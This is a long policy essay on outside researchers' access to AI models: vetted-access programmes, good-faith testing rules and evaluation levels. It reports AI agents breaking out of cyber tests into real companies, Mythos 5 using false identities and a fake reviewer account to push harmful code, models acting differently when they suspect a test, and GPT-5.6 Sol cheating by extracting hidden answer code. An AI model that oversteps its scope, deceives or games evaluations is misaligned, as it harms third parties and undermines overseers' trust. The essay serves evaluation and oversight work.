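A hypothetical example shows why the problem is hard and how registration could help. Suppose a developer has ten million ordinary accounts, 1,000 attackers and 1,000 researchers. Its filter flags 0.01% of the ordinary accounts, 90% of the attackers and 50% of the researchers. Then 80% of the researchers register, and the developer exempts registered accounts from the filter. Vetting is imperfect, so 5% of the attackers also manage to register.

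| Group | Accounts | Flagged without registration | Flagged with registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 10,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Attackers | 1,000 | 900 | 855 |
| Researchers | 1,000 | 500 | 100 |
| Total | 10,002,000 | 2,400 | 1,955 |

Without registration, researchers hold about one account in 10,000 but receive 500 of the 2,400 flags, or 21%. The filter rarely flags ordinary users, but there are so many of them that they receive more flags than attackers do. A developer that closed every flagged account would wrongly close 1,500 of the 2,400.

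Registration spares 400 researchers from bans. Fifty attackers also pass the vetting, and the filter would have caught 45 of them, so the developer spares almost nine researchers for each additional attacker it misses. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what those 45 attackers can do. If registered accounts get only the ordinary model with its usual refusals, the attackers gain some time and freedom from bans. If the accounts also get a model with looser restrictions, a single competent attacker might do enough damage to outweigh the benefit to all 400 researchers.

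The 5% is the most worrying figure because attackers have good reason to learn how the vetting works. If 20% passed, the filter would miss another 180 attackers instead of another 45.

A developer can reduce that risk by leaving the filter on for registered accounts and having a person review each flag before anyone loses access. In the example, there would be 445 flags to review. A reviewer who can compare the prompts with the study plan should catch some of the 45 attackers, and most of the 400 researchers would never notice they had been flagged.

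### Vetted access for cybersecurity

Developers have meanwhile built a related system called vetted access, mainly for people who use AI for security work and biology. It loosens safety restrictions for users once the company has checked their identity and purpose. In November 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 is available to the general public, and Claude Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards for approved users. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains that Fable's classifiers block most biology research and high-risk security tasks, such as writing code to exploit a flaw. An older Claude model then answers instead. A wrongly flagged user therefore gets a weaker answer but doesn't necessarily lose the account, which is considerably better than a ban.

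Anthropic has also made the filters more selective. In early testing, Fable 5.2 produced about 55% fewer blocks than the previous version, with security blocks down about 60% and biology blocks down about 40%. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, better filters can help researchers without requiring anyone to register.

Security professionals apply through the Cyber Verification Program, which Anthropic expanded in October 2026. The company's help page, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, sets out three levels:

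| Level | Who can apply | What it is for | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Analysing malware, investigating incidents, confirming flaws | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations only | Authorised simulated attacks and writing exploits | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand |
| Specialized Access | Organisations only | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

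Individuals need a paid plan and government photo identification, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation that wants Red Team Access must also vouch for security measures such as background checks and company-controlled devices, and show evidence of its testing work. Some approvals are quick. AppSec Santa (2026), a software security newsletter, describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved the same afternoon.

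The level of approval greatly affects what a researcher can do. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 attempted ten multistage cyber operations five times each. Without approval, Anthropic's safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. An independent researcher studying AI-run attacks can get approval within days, but only for a level at which most such experiments still fail.

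OpenAI runs a similar programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. AppSec Santa writes that OpenAI restricted its security model GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders in April 2026, two weeks after Anthropic launched its own scheme.

### Vetted access for biology

Biologists have gained access more slowly. Fable sends most biology research to a weaker model, which affects a great deal of normal science. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the September 2026 announcement of the previous version, says that newer filters had cut mistaken blocks on elementary biology and medical questions by 85%, but that questions about life sciences research and development would still go to weaker models. Anthropic had set up a Life Sciences Verification Program for professionals with the US government, but the program had admitted only its first participants by then. Mythos 5.1 was initially open only to some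 US organisations, with wider access to follow, so even a well-qualified virologist in Nairobi or Paris had to wait.

OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing useful work. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a less restricted version of its services to "select institutions" that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls, among other things, before giving them access. The programme excludes independent scientists and small laboratories without a service agreement.

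Access rules can reasonably be stricter in biology than in cybersecurity, because nobody can recall a virus the way a company can patch software. Institutions also have safety committees and laboratory inspections that an individual lacks. The drawback is that the people who get access will mostly be those who already have good connections and funding.

### Why vetted access is not a technical safe harbour

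These programmes help people use a model for security or biology, but they do much less for someone who wants to test the model itself. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a jailbreak can get exploit code out of Fable. Access to Mythos would not help, because it comes without some of the safeguards the researcher wants to test. The researcher has to attack the public version of Fable, from an account that Anthropic could restrict. Anthropic does pay for such tests, but the two outside organisations it commissioned to attack Fable 5.1's security safeguards were invited to do so.

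The security programme also changes only the cyber safeguards, and Anthropic says its usage policy "still applies in full". A sociologist testing for racial bias, or a psychologist checking how Claude responds to a suicidal teenager, cannot apply for an equivalent level. The safe harbour proposed by Longpre and colleagues would cover both.

Approved users aren't guaranteed access either. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw it "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. This is much like the discretion to judge good faith that Longpre and colleagues wanted companies to give up in their legal promises. Discretion over access is easier to defend, because a company that discovers an attacker among its vetted users has to act immediately. But the company could still give reasons and hear an appeal afterwards.

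The programmes show that a company can check large numbers of strangers fairly quickly. Monitoring also continues after approval. Participants must normally let Anthropic retain their data, and by default people review automated safety flags. A technical safe harbour could use the same vetting and monitoring for people who test Claude's own safeguards.

### Should researchers register first or appeal afterwards?

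Registration suits a long, planned study because it prevents an interruption halfway through, which can ruin an experiment if the model changes before the researcher regains access. It also gives the developer time to check who the researcher is.

Registration requires the researcher to tell the company about the study in advance, which may be awkward when the company does not want it done. If the developer knows which accounts belong to testers, it can also treat them differently, even unintentionally, and the findings may no longer describe what the public gets. Approval through a university hides the individual researcher's identity, but the company can still tell that the traffic is research. A team could repeat part of its test from an ordinary account, though that account would have no protection unless the safe harbour explicitly covered it.

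An appeal is open to people who never thought of themselves as researchers, such as a journalist who stumbles on a dangerous answer and tries to reproduce it. It also helps ordinary users, whereas registration does nothing for the 1,000 whom the filter flags in the invented example, who outnumber the researchers by two to one. The drawback is that people lose access before they can appeal, and the company must employ people to hear appeals, including those from attackers pretending to be researchers.

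Existing appeals are limited. In an email to an approved security user, which Fintable (2026) has published, Anthropic offers a form for contesting mistaken blocks and says staff will review the specific block. Applicants rejected by the cyber programme can reapply after seven days. Neither procedure lets users appeal the loss of an account. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give reasons for suspending an account and to handle complaints. Anthropic publishes reports on enforcement and complaints under the Act, but the reports cover only certain features of Claude.ai, its chat service, while researchers who send thousands of prompts generally use the API.

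To protect researchers, a developer would probably have to offer both, because each reaches people the other misses. It could also make the wait for an appeal less disruptive. Fable already passes a blocked request to a weaker model, and a developer could similarly limit a suspicious account to low-risk requests until someone has reviewed the case. The researcher might lose a week of the experiment but would keep the account that their other work depends on.

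## What may a good-faith researcher do?

Anyone who decides a banned researcher's appeal needs a standard for judging whether the research was done in good faith. Researchers need the same standard when they plan their work.

In 2024 AI research had no settled standard for what a good-faith researcher may do. Longpre and colleagues found that researchers disagreed about which forms of red teaming were acceptable, whether to warn a company before publishing, and whether to release the prompts they had used. Companies also differed, even in how likely they were to answer someone who reported a flaw. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, the developer Cohere was unusually permissive and allowed "intentional stress testing of the API and adversarial attacks" if researchers disclosed flaws properly. But in software, "stress testing" often means flooding a service with requests to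 see when it fails, and it isn't clear that Cohere wanted outsiders to do that.

### Rules of engagement

Professional security testers settle most of this in writing before a test begins. The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, published in 2008 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes rules of engagement, a document agreed between testers and the organisation being tested. It limits the test and authorises the testers to do what it lists without asking again. NIST's template covers the systems that testers may attack and those they must leave alone, the dates, the techniques, the handling of data and the people to call. The two sides also agree in advance when to halt the test, what to do if a real attacker appears during it, and how to resume afterwards.

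An invited evaluator can negotiate such a document, but an uninvited researcher has to rely on whatever policy the developer has published. That policy has to cover thousands of people and cannot set dates for each of them, but it can still define the scope, rule out some techniques and give an address for questions. The May 2026 rules of Anthropic's bug bounty also require testers to open accounts with a HackerOne email address and attach their HackerOne name to the requests they send, which helps Anthropic distinguish participants from attackers.

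A researcher whose plan falls outside the published rules can ask the company about it but may get no reply. A written, dated plan with limits and stopping points is still worthwhile, because a company or a court will judge good faith afterwards from what the researcher did.

### What the written duties cover

Longpre and colleagues' 2024 draft lists duties that researchers accept in return for the company's promises. HackerOne's 2026 statement instead defines good faith and gives a few examples of bad conduct. NIST's template leaves the two sides to fill in the details.

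**Scope.** Both model texts allow researchers to test only systems that the company controls or has opened to them. This works for a chatbot, but the limits are less clear for an AI agent that acts on other companies' websites. For agents, NIST's practice of also listing what is off limits is more useful.

**Personal data.** Under the 2024 draft, researchers may not intentionally access, change or use other people's data. If a flaw exposes such data, they must stop testing, report it immediately and delete every copy. HackerOne's statement has no instructions for a researcher who comes across personal data by accident.

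The stricter rule works well for a security flaw in a website, where one exposed record proves the flaw exists, but poorly for research on memorisation. Models sometimes repeat personal details from their training data, and a researcher who had to stop at the first phone number could never measure how often this happens. A workable policy would let the researcher continue, mask the details automatically and keep only the count.

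**Harm and disruption.** Longpre and colleagues rule out disrupting systems, destroying data and harming other users' experience. HackerOne's examples of bad conduct mention only "unnecessary" damage to systems, so its statement may allow minor damage that a test can't avoid. Anthropic bans attempts to knock out its service, and it also bans tools that generate "substantial amounts of traffic". It doesn't give a number, so a researcher planning 50,000 automated requests would have to ask whether they are allowed.

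Anthropic requires testers to stop once they have proved a flaw, but HackerOne's statement has no equivalent rule. In tests of dangerous knowledge, a reasonable place to stop is the answer that shows the safeguard has failed. The researcher doesn't need the rest of the dangerous instructions to prove the failure, and is safer without them.

**Reporting.** Under all these texts, researchers are expected to report what they find to the company, and under the 2024 draft they also keep it confidential for an agreed period. Anthropic also wants researchers to report any data they saw by accident. When researchers delete other people's data, they should keep their own log of commands and times, because without it nobody can later check whether the research stayed within its limits.

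Anthropic still reserves the final say over who is acting in good faith, but in its May 2026 rules it added that it will generally presume good faith in anyone who follows them. Detailed rules therefore help even researchers who find them restrictive, because those researchers can cite their compliance as evidence of good faith.

### Sorting conduct by what it touches

The researcher's duties get stricter as a test moves from the model's answers towards other people's property. A forbidden answer that stays on the researcher's screen harms almost nobody. A request that slows the service affects other customers, and a test that reaches a third party's server affects someone who never agreed to it.

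The table shows roughly what a researcher may and may not do if a developer has adopted something like the two model texts. On points those texts don't cover, the entries follow Anthropic's bounty rules or ordinary security practice.

| What the test touches | Normally allowed | Allowed with notice or agreement | Outside any protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's outputs | Asking, from one's own account, for answers that the usage policy forbids | Tests likely to produce seriously dangerous material | Content that is illegal to produce; using a dangerous answer to do harm |
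| The live service | Automated tests at a volume that other users won't notice | Heavy traffic | Knocking out the service |
| Other users' accounts and data | Invented data and test accounts | Continuing a study after it has exposed real data | Taking over accounts; deliberately reading or keeping people's data |
| The developer's business systems | Proving a flaw in a system that the company has opened to testers, and going no further | Exploring further to see how much an attacker could reach; trying to deceive staff | Browsing or copying files; demanding money for a report |
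| Third parties | Mock websites that the researcher controls | Real systems whose owners have agreed | Everyone else's systems, whatever the developer says |

Few developers have adopted such texts, and Anthropic's bounty programme nearly reverses the first column. It covers flaws in the company's infrastructure and code but excludes jailbreaks and harmful content, which have a separate email address for reports. Researchers who look for a way into Anthropic's servers therefore have fuller written rules than those who try to get harmful content from Claude, although breaking into servers can do much more damage.

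### Cathedral and Anthropic

Testing of business systems caused a public argument in October 2026. Cathedral, a cybersecurity startup founded by former members of DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting body, took part in Anthropic's bug bounty and used AI agents to look for a way into its systems. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that the agents found one in less than 12 hours, through flaws in third-party business software. They reached meeting transcripts, salary and job-offer information, and Slack messages. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of its sales, personnel and IT systems, which held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. Cathedral did not reach the source code or model weights.

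Inc. Russia's summary of the Washington Post's report gives both companies' versions. Cathedral wrote that it had minimised its access to data, in line with accepted practice, had told Anthropic about the flaws in early October, and had also notified the software's makers. Anthropic said that Cathedral had broken the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it did inside the systems, and had exaggerated the consequences for national security. Anthropic added that it had detected some of the activity through its own monitoring before Cathedral reported it, that it had cut off access the same day, and that the researchers had turned to outside software only after failing for several days to break into Anthropic's own.

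Nobody seriously disputes that the flaw was real. Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the AI startup Cognition, reviewed the findings and called them serious. He thought Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. But neither the importance of a flaw nor a complaint from an embarrassed company shows whether the researcher broke the rules in finding it.

The two sides appeal to much the same standard. Cathedral says it took the minimum, and Anthropic's rules of May 2026 allow the minimum that reasonably proves a flaw. They disagree about how much Cathedral opened and whether it told Anthropic about all of it. Meeting transcripts, pay details and chat messages together seem like more than Cathedral needed to prove one flaw, unless each came from a separate system whose exposure it had to prove. A complete log would probably settle this. Without one, an outsider has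 to choose between the accounts of two parties that each have a stake in the matter. Three federal agencies had recently hired Cathedral, which gained from a finding that looked serious, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had reason to play the finding down.

Anthropic can give permission to test only its own systems. It evidently expected some reports about other companies' products, because its rules say it may pay $100 for flaws that third parties fix. But if Cathedral's agents tested machines that a supplier runs, they needed the supplier's consent as well, and neither account mentions any. A bounty programme could prevent much of this trouble by listing the outside services it uses and saying which suppliers have agreed to testing.

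### The OpenAI dismissals

Employees can also break a company's rules while helping someone test it. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information", according to a spokesperson quoted by CNBC. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to the two men and to third parties.

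OpenAI disputed this. It said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors and was committed to embedding them in the company, and that working closely with independent safety organisations remained a core part of its safety effort.

Both accounts could be accurate, because a message to an evaluator can contain sensitive information, and sending it would then be both the communication and the breach. CNBC's report doesn't settle the two points that matter: which information the employees shared, and whether anyone had authorised them to share it with those evaluators. It also doesn't give the third employee's explanation.

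The model safe harbours don't cover employees. They are promises to researchers who study a company's systems from outside, whereas an employee owes the company confidentiality under an employment contract. But an evaluator who works inside a company needs staff to answer questions candidly, and often to volunteer facts the evaluator didn't know to ask about. If employees think a frank message could end their careers, the evaluator will hear only what the company has prepared.

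Written rules could remove much of the uncertainty. A company's agreement with an evaluator can list the subjects that any employee may discuss without asking, and the few that need clearance, such as the design of unreleased models. It can also give employees a way to raise concerns directly with the evaluator. An employee who kept to those limits would then have a much better defence against dismissal, and the company would have a much stronger case for dismissing someone who ignored them.

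### When the tester's agents leave the test

Cathedral chose its target, but in the summer of 2026 several invited evaluators attacked organisations they had never heard of, because the AI models they were testing went beyond the test.

OpenAI (2026) reported two such cases on 4 August. The first happened at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body. AISI had built simulated networks and told AI agents to break into them and retrieve a hidden piece of data. It left the agents' internet access on so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, to measure the models' full ability. The instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they had to leave alone, but did not cover what the agents could do on the open internet.

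Some agents used it to look for another way into the simulation. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used a login token that a different developer's agent had left exposed, and opened accounts with outside companies. AISI counted these as unsanctioned actions because they involved real services and the task did not require them. It acknowledged that the gap in its instructions may have contributed. AISI's monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the evaluation began. Staff contained the activity within about an hour, but AISI did not tell OpenAI until 3 August.

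Lupa.cz's *OpenAI přiznala další úniky AI agentů z testovacího prostředí na internet* reports 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 used false identities to try to get harmful code into a public software project, but the project's maintainer rejected it.

The second case came from Irregular, a company that runs security tests for several developers. It had meant to isolate the test from the internet, and the instructions told the models that they had no connection, but a configuration mistake gave them one. The fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, so an OpenAI model broke into the real site.

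Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents at Irregular a few days earlier. It had reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found six in which Claude got into the systems of outside organisations, affecting three in total. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that neither it nor Irregular knew about the faulty configuration. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026) describes a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The earliest incident happened in April, about three months before anyone noticed.

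Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, whereas AISI's figure is one in 12. AISI counted much smaller transgressions, such as opening an account, and deliberately put its agents online, so the two rates can't be used to compare how careful the testers were. Still, one in 12 is a high rate for a test in which AISI had written down which systems were off limits, so a list of forbidden targets is evidently not enough when an agent can reach everything else.

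### Could the agents have stopped themselves?

Mondaq's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds For Organizations Deploying AI Agents* describes an internal Anthropic research model that broke into a real application, recognised that the machine was not part of the exercise, and stopped. The other models mostly dismissed their doubts. Mythos 5 considered whether its attack would be real, then decided that it was still in a simulation, partly because the calendar showed 2026. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 concluded in two of its four runs that the testers had included the real company on purpose.

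Anthropic made these mistakes more likely by telling the models that they had no internet access, so a real website looked like part of the test. A tester who wrongly tells an agent it is offline is worse off than one who says nothing. The reliable remedy is a technical barrier that limits the agent to approved addresses, plus a person or program that watches its traffic and can shut it down. AISI's monitoring caught its agents within days, which suggests that monitoring can work even without the barrier.

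### Who answers for the agent?

Nobody can sue or prosecute a model, so responsibility falls on the people and organisations that set it to work. When a researcher works uninvited, that usually means the researcher alone. A researcher who starts an agent, gives it a goal and connects it to the internet is responsible for the systems it reaches, just as they would be if they had written an ordinary program that attacked the wrong address.

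An accident can still happen in good faith. HackerOne's definition covers work carried out in a manner "designed" to avoid harm, so the researcher's precautions matter as well as the outcome. A researcher who confined the agent to a mock network, watched it and stopped it when it escaped has a good claim to protection under the safe harbour of the company whose model it was, but one who left it running overnight with an open connection does not. The 2024 draft can produce a similar result, since it forbids intentional access to others' data and requires people to stop and report accidental access. But neither text binds the owner of the server the agent entered. The researcher may lack the intent that hacking laws generally require and still have to pay for the damage if a court finds negligence.

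When tests by invited evaluators have gone wrong, at least two organisations have usually contributed. Irregular ran the faulty environment, but Anthropic's prompt set no limits on where Claude could look. AISI chose to connect the agents and wrote their instructions, and the models were running without filters that would ordinarily restrain them. Mondaq reports that Anthropic believes its usual safeguards would have blocked what Claude did at Irregular. If so, removing them for a test leaves containment to whoever runs the test, and the developer should check that the tester can contain the model before handing it over.

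In a letter of 10 August, which Rep. Casar's office (2026) published, US lawmakers asked Anthropic for more information about the incidents, including any potential negligence, and complained that it had not released the logs. They understandably looked to the developer first, since Anthropic makes the model and has far more money than its testing partner. But a rule that always blamed the developer would give evaluators little reason to secure their own equipment, and would give developers a good excuse to stop lending them unrestricted models.

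It would be fairer to divide responsibility according to what each party controls. The developer would be responsible for the model it supplied and for anything it knew about the model's behaviour but did not disclose. The evaluator would be responsible for the network, the permissions and the monitoring, and whoever wrote the instructions would be responsible for those. After July 2026, neither the developer nor the evaluator could plausibly call an escape unforeseeable. OpenAI said in August that it would review how it agrees scope with outside testers, when it allows internet access or weaker safeguards, and what should make a test stop. These are largely the items left to be filled in on NIST's 2008 template.

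The two sides also need to agree on who warns the victims, and how quickly. Anthropic found all three of its incidents by 24 July and notified the affected organisations on 27 July, though it was still trying to reach one of them when it made the incidents public. The other two had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them.

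## How much access does testing a model require?

The access a test requires depends on what the tester hopes to claim. Evaluators who want to know what a model can do ask for it without its usual filters, despite the danger, because when a filter blocks a request, they can't tell whether the model could have carried it out. AISI had switched off these filters before its agents acted in unintended ways in July. But testing whether the filters work requires the model exactly as the public gets it.

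The access a test requires depends most on whether the claim is that a model does something or that it doesn't. A journalist with an ordinary account can prove that a chatbot gives out dangerous instructions by getting it to do so once. Showing that it never will is much harder, because a prompt nobody has tried might still work. Most of the reassurances developers offer are claims that a model won't do something.

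### Model, information and time

In a January 2026 paper on levels of access, Charnock and colleagues distinguish three things an evaluator needs: access to the model, information about it, and time. They propose three levels of access, partly to clarify an EU code of practice that asks developers for "appropriate" access without defining the term.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 adds | Level 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
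| Model | Black-box queries, including to versions without refusals or filters; the model's written reasoning; versions saved during training | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data; word probabilities; the filters' verdicts on each prompt | Activations; gradients, which show how small changes inside the model would alter its output; the filters themselves |
| Information | The standing instructions the model receives; sensitive topics in its training data; how its filters work and perform | Deployment settings and tools; detailed methods of the developer's own tests | A breakdown of the training data; full internal test reports; the thresholds at which filters act |
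| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Might suit | A minor update or a low-risk model | A large jump in ability | A release decision that depends on the result |

Level 1 counts as black-box access, but it provides far more than customers get and more than many evaluators have had. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. That is enough time to run existing tests and try obvious attacks, but rarely enough to design a new test or repeat one that broke. Charnock and colleagues thought in January that developers could already offer Level 2. They knew of no outside evaluator that had used full white-box access to test a model with private weights, so the evidence for Level 3 comes mostly from models that anyone can download.

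More of one kind of access only partly makes up for less of another. Access to word probabilities can save an evaluator who is short of time some repeated queries, but a large set of internal reports is little use to someone with three days to read it. Some information is easy to provide and very useful. For example, if a model won't answer a question, evaluators may be able to tell from its standing instructions whether it lacks the information or has been instructed not to give it.

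### What black-box tests miss

The argument that outsiders need to do more than ask a model questions and read its answers goes back to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper and colleagues. Casper is also an author of the January paper. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) summarises the main objections to testing a model only through its answers. Evaluators can try only a limited number of inputs, and their assumptions influence which ones they choose. They may also misjudge why a model gave a particular answer, because they don't know how it was designed.

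Backdoors show how serious the first objection is. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. Suppose the trigger is a particular eight-digit number in the prompt. There are 100 million such numbers, so an evaluator who doesn't know the right one could send thousands of prompts and see only good behaviour. White-box access lets the evaluator look for traces of the backdoor inside the model, though it doesn't guarantee that they will find it.

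A version without safeguards helps with a more common problem, which is telling whether a released model that declines to help design a pathogen is unable to help or only refusing. The difference matters because somebody may later find a way round the refusal. Removing the filters also lets testers see what harmful actions a model will take. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the AISI agent that tried to get harmful code into a public project also opened a second account to pose as an independent reviewer and vouch for the code. Working filters might have ended that run before anyone learned that the model would do this.

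Even an unfiltered model may not show its full ability if evaluators give it poor tools or too little computing time. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a hacking test in which AISI raised the model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI recommends that evaluators report such a score as a lower bound.

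Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. An evaluator who can read the original text, not just a summary, has a better chance of telling whether the model refused a task or failed at it, or of noticing that it found the answer key instead of solving the problem. But the reasoning text is also model output, and it may leave out something that affected the answer.

Researchers can fine-tune a model to test whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or hid it. If a little extra training brings the ability back, it was only hidden. This matters particularly when customers can fine-tune the model themselves or someone might steal the weights.

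Evaluators with access to a model's activations can look for internal patterns associated with, for example, deception, and change them to see whether the model's behaviour changes too. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments in which such methods uncovered dangerous abilities that ordinary prompting had missed. This is good evidence that black-box tests can make a model look safer than it is, but weaker evidence that white-box tests can rule a danger out, since researchers may misread the patterns they find.

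### How many tests does a claim need?

Even when black-box access is the right kind of access, a limit on the number of queries limits what an evaluator can conclude. Suppose a model fails at an unknown rate *p*, and an evaluator runs *n* independent tests without seeing a failure. The chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the failure rate at which that chance is only 5%, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. When *p* is small, the solution is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

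| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

If a model completes 300 trials without a failure, an evaluator can claim a failure rate below 1%. Claiming a rate below 0.01% takes 30,000 such trials. An evaluator allowed 500 queries a day for 20 business days could run 10,000 tests and claim at best a rate below 0.03%, however safe the model is. A developer can easily lift the cap for short questions, but even 300 runs may cost too much for AI agents that work on each task for hours.

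A small sample can easily miss a rare failure. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs from its security tests and found six break-ins. At that rate, an outside evaluator with 300 runs would have had about a 1% chance of seeing one, and would have needed roughly 70,000 runs for a 95% chance.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and representative of the use the claim covers. Three hundred rewordings of one question are not 300 independent tests. The bound is also a poor guide to the risk from attackers, because they search for a prompt that works and then reuse it, rather than sending a random sample. A claim that safeguards will hold against experts therefore has to be based on how hard skilled people tried to break them and what tools they used.

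An evaluator who can see a model's word probabilities sometimes needs far fewer queries. If the model must answer yes or no, for example, one query may show that it would answer yes once in 50,000 tries. Without the probabilities, the evaluator would have to ask tens of thousands of times to learn this. The probabilities help less with long tasks, which can go wrong in many different ways.

### When the model suspects a test

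Evaluators also learn little from a clean run if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Suppose a model always behaves well when it detects a test, which it does in 270 of 300 trials, and never mistakes real use for a test. Only the other 30 trials are informative, so the upper bound on its rate of bad behaviour in real use rises from 1% to about 10%. If the model detects the test every time, no number of clean trials gives an upper bound.

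Evaluators can't easily tell which trials are informative. They have relied largely on remarks in a model's written reasoning that a scenario looks artificial. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, from tests of unreleased models, that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected. The monitors it considers review an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, which are also most of what a black-box evaluator can see.

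A model may suspect that it is being tested without saying so. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites Anthropic's study of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, which said it suspected a test 0.8% of the time. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internals found unspoken suspicion 6.5% of the time. The rate seems to be much higher for the newest model, Mythos 5.2, though Anthropic measured it differently. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the internal evidence linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made. The post's complaint that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour is reasonable.

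Two experiments suggest that thinking about being tested can make a model behave better or worse. Apollo, which tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI on a version of the model o3 and edited its reasoning partway through. Removing thoughts about being tested raised the rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such thoughts lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. So o3 behaved better when it thought about being tested, as most people would fear.

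OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen found the reverse in November. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), they compared how six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. In many runs, the model apparently misidentified the test's purpose. The success rate was 61.3% in runs where the model correctly identified the purpose as respecting warnings, but 22.8% where it took the purpose to be resisting malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that the tests and real cases were only approximately matched and that six models are a small sample.

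Evaluators therefore have to measure how each model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test, rather than assume that real behaviour is somewhat worse than test behaviour. This takes more than ordinary queries. Apollo's experiment required editing the model's reasoning. Anthropic went further with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview by suppressing their internal signals of being tested, and saw some increase in certain kinds of bad behaviour. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have the same control wherever a developer uses it. Apollo stands to gain from deeper access, but these results support its case because nobody could have obtained them through a customer's account.

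### What METR received for GPT-5.6 Sol

In practice, evaluators get access closer to Level 1. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received API access to the final model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards, and could read the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI also supplied updated answers to a risk questionnaire and a guide to setting up Codex for outside testers. METR doesn't mention fine-tuning or activations.

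METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that the model can complete half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on what to do about this:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
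|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible, based on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. Access to activations probably wouldn't have produced a better number, because the problems were with the tasks and the scoring. More information from OpenAI did help, although METR had to trust scores it had not produced.

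METR's other main conclusion was that OpenAI's own monitoring offered some reassurance. OpenAI had noticed and reported cheating and concealment by the model, and METR reasoned that a company that catches these would probably catch worse. But if a future model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. It wrote that an ordinary test before release cannot settle whether a model has done so, because an evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems. No level of access to the model alone would settle the question, which is the main argument for employee-like access.

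### Studying real use without reading the chats

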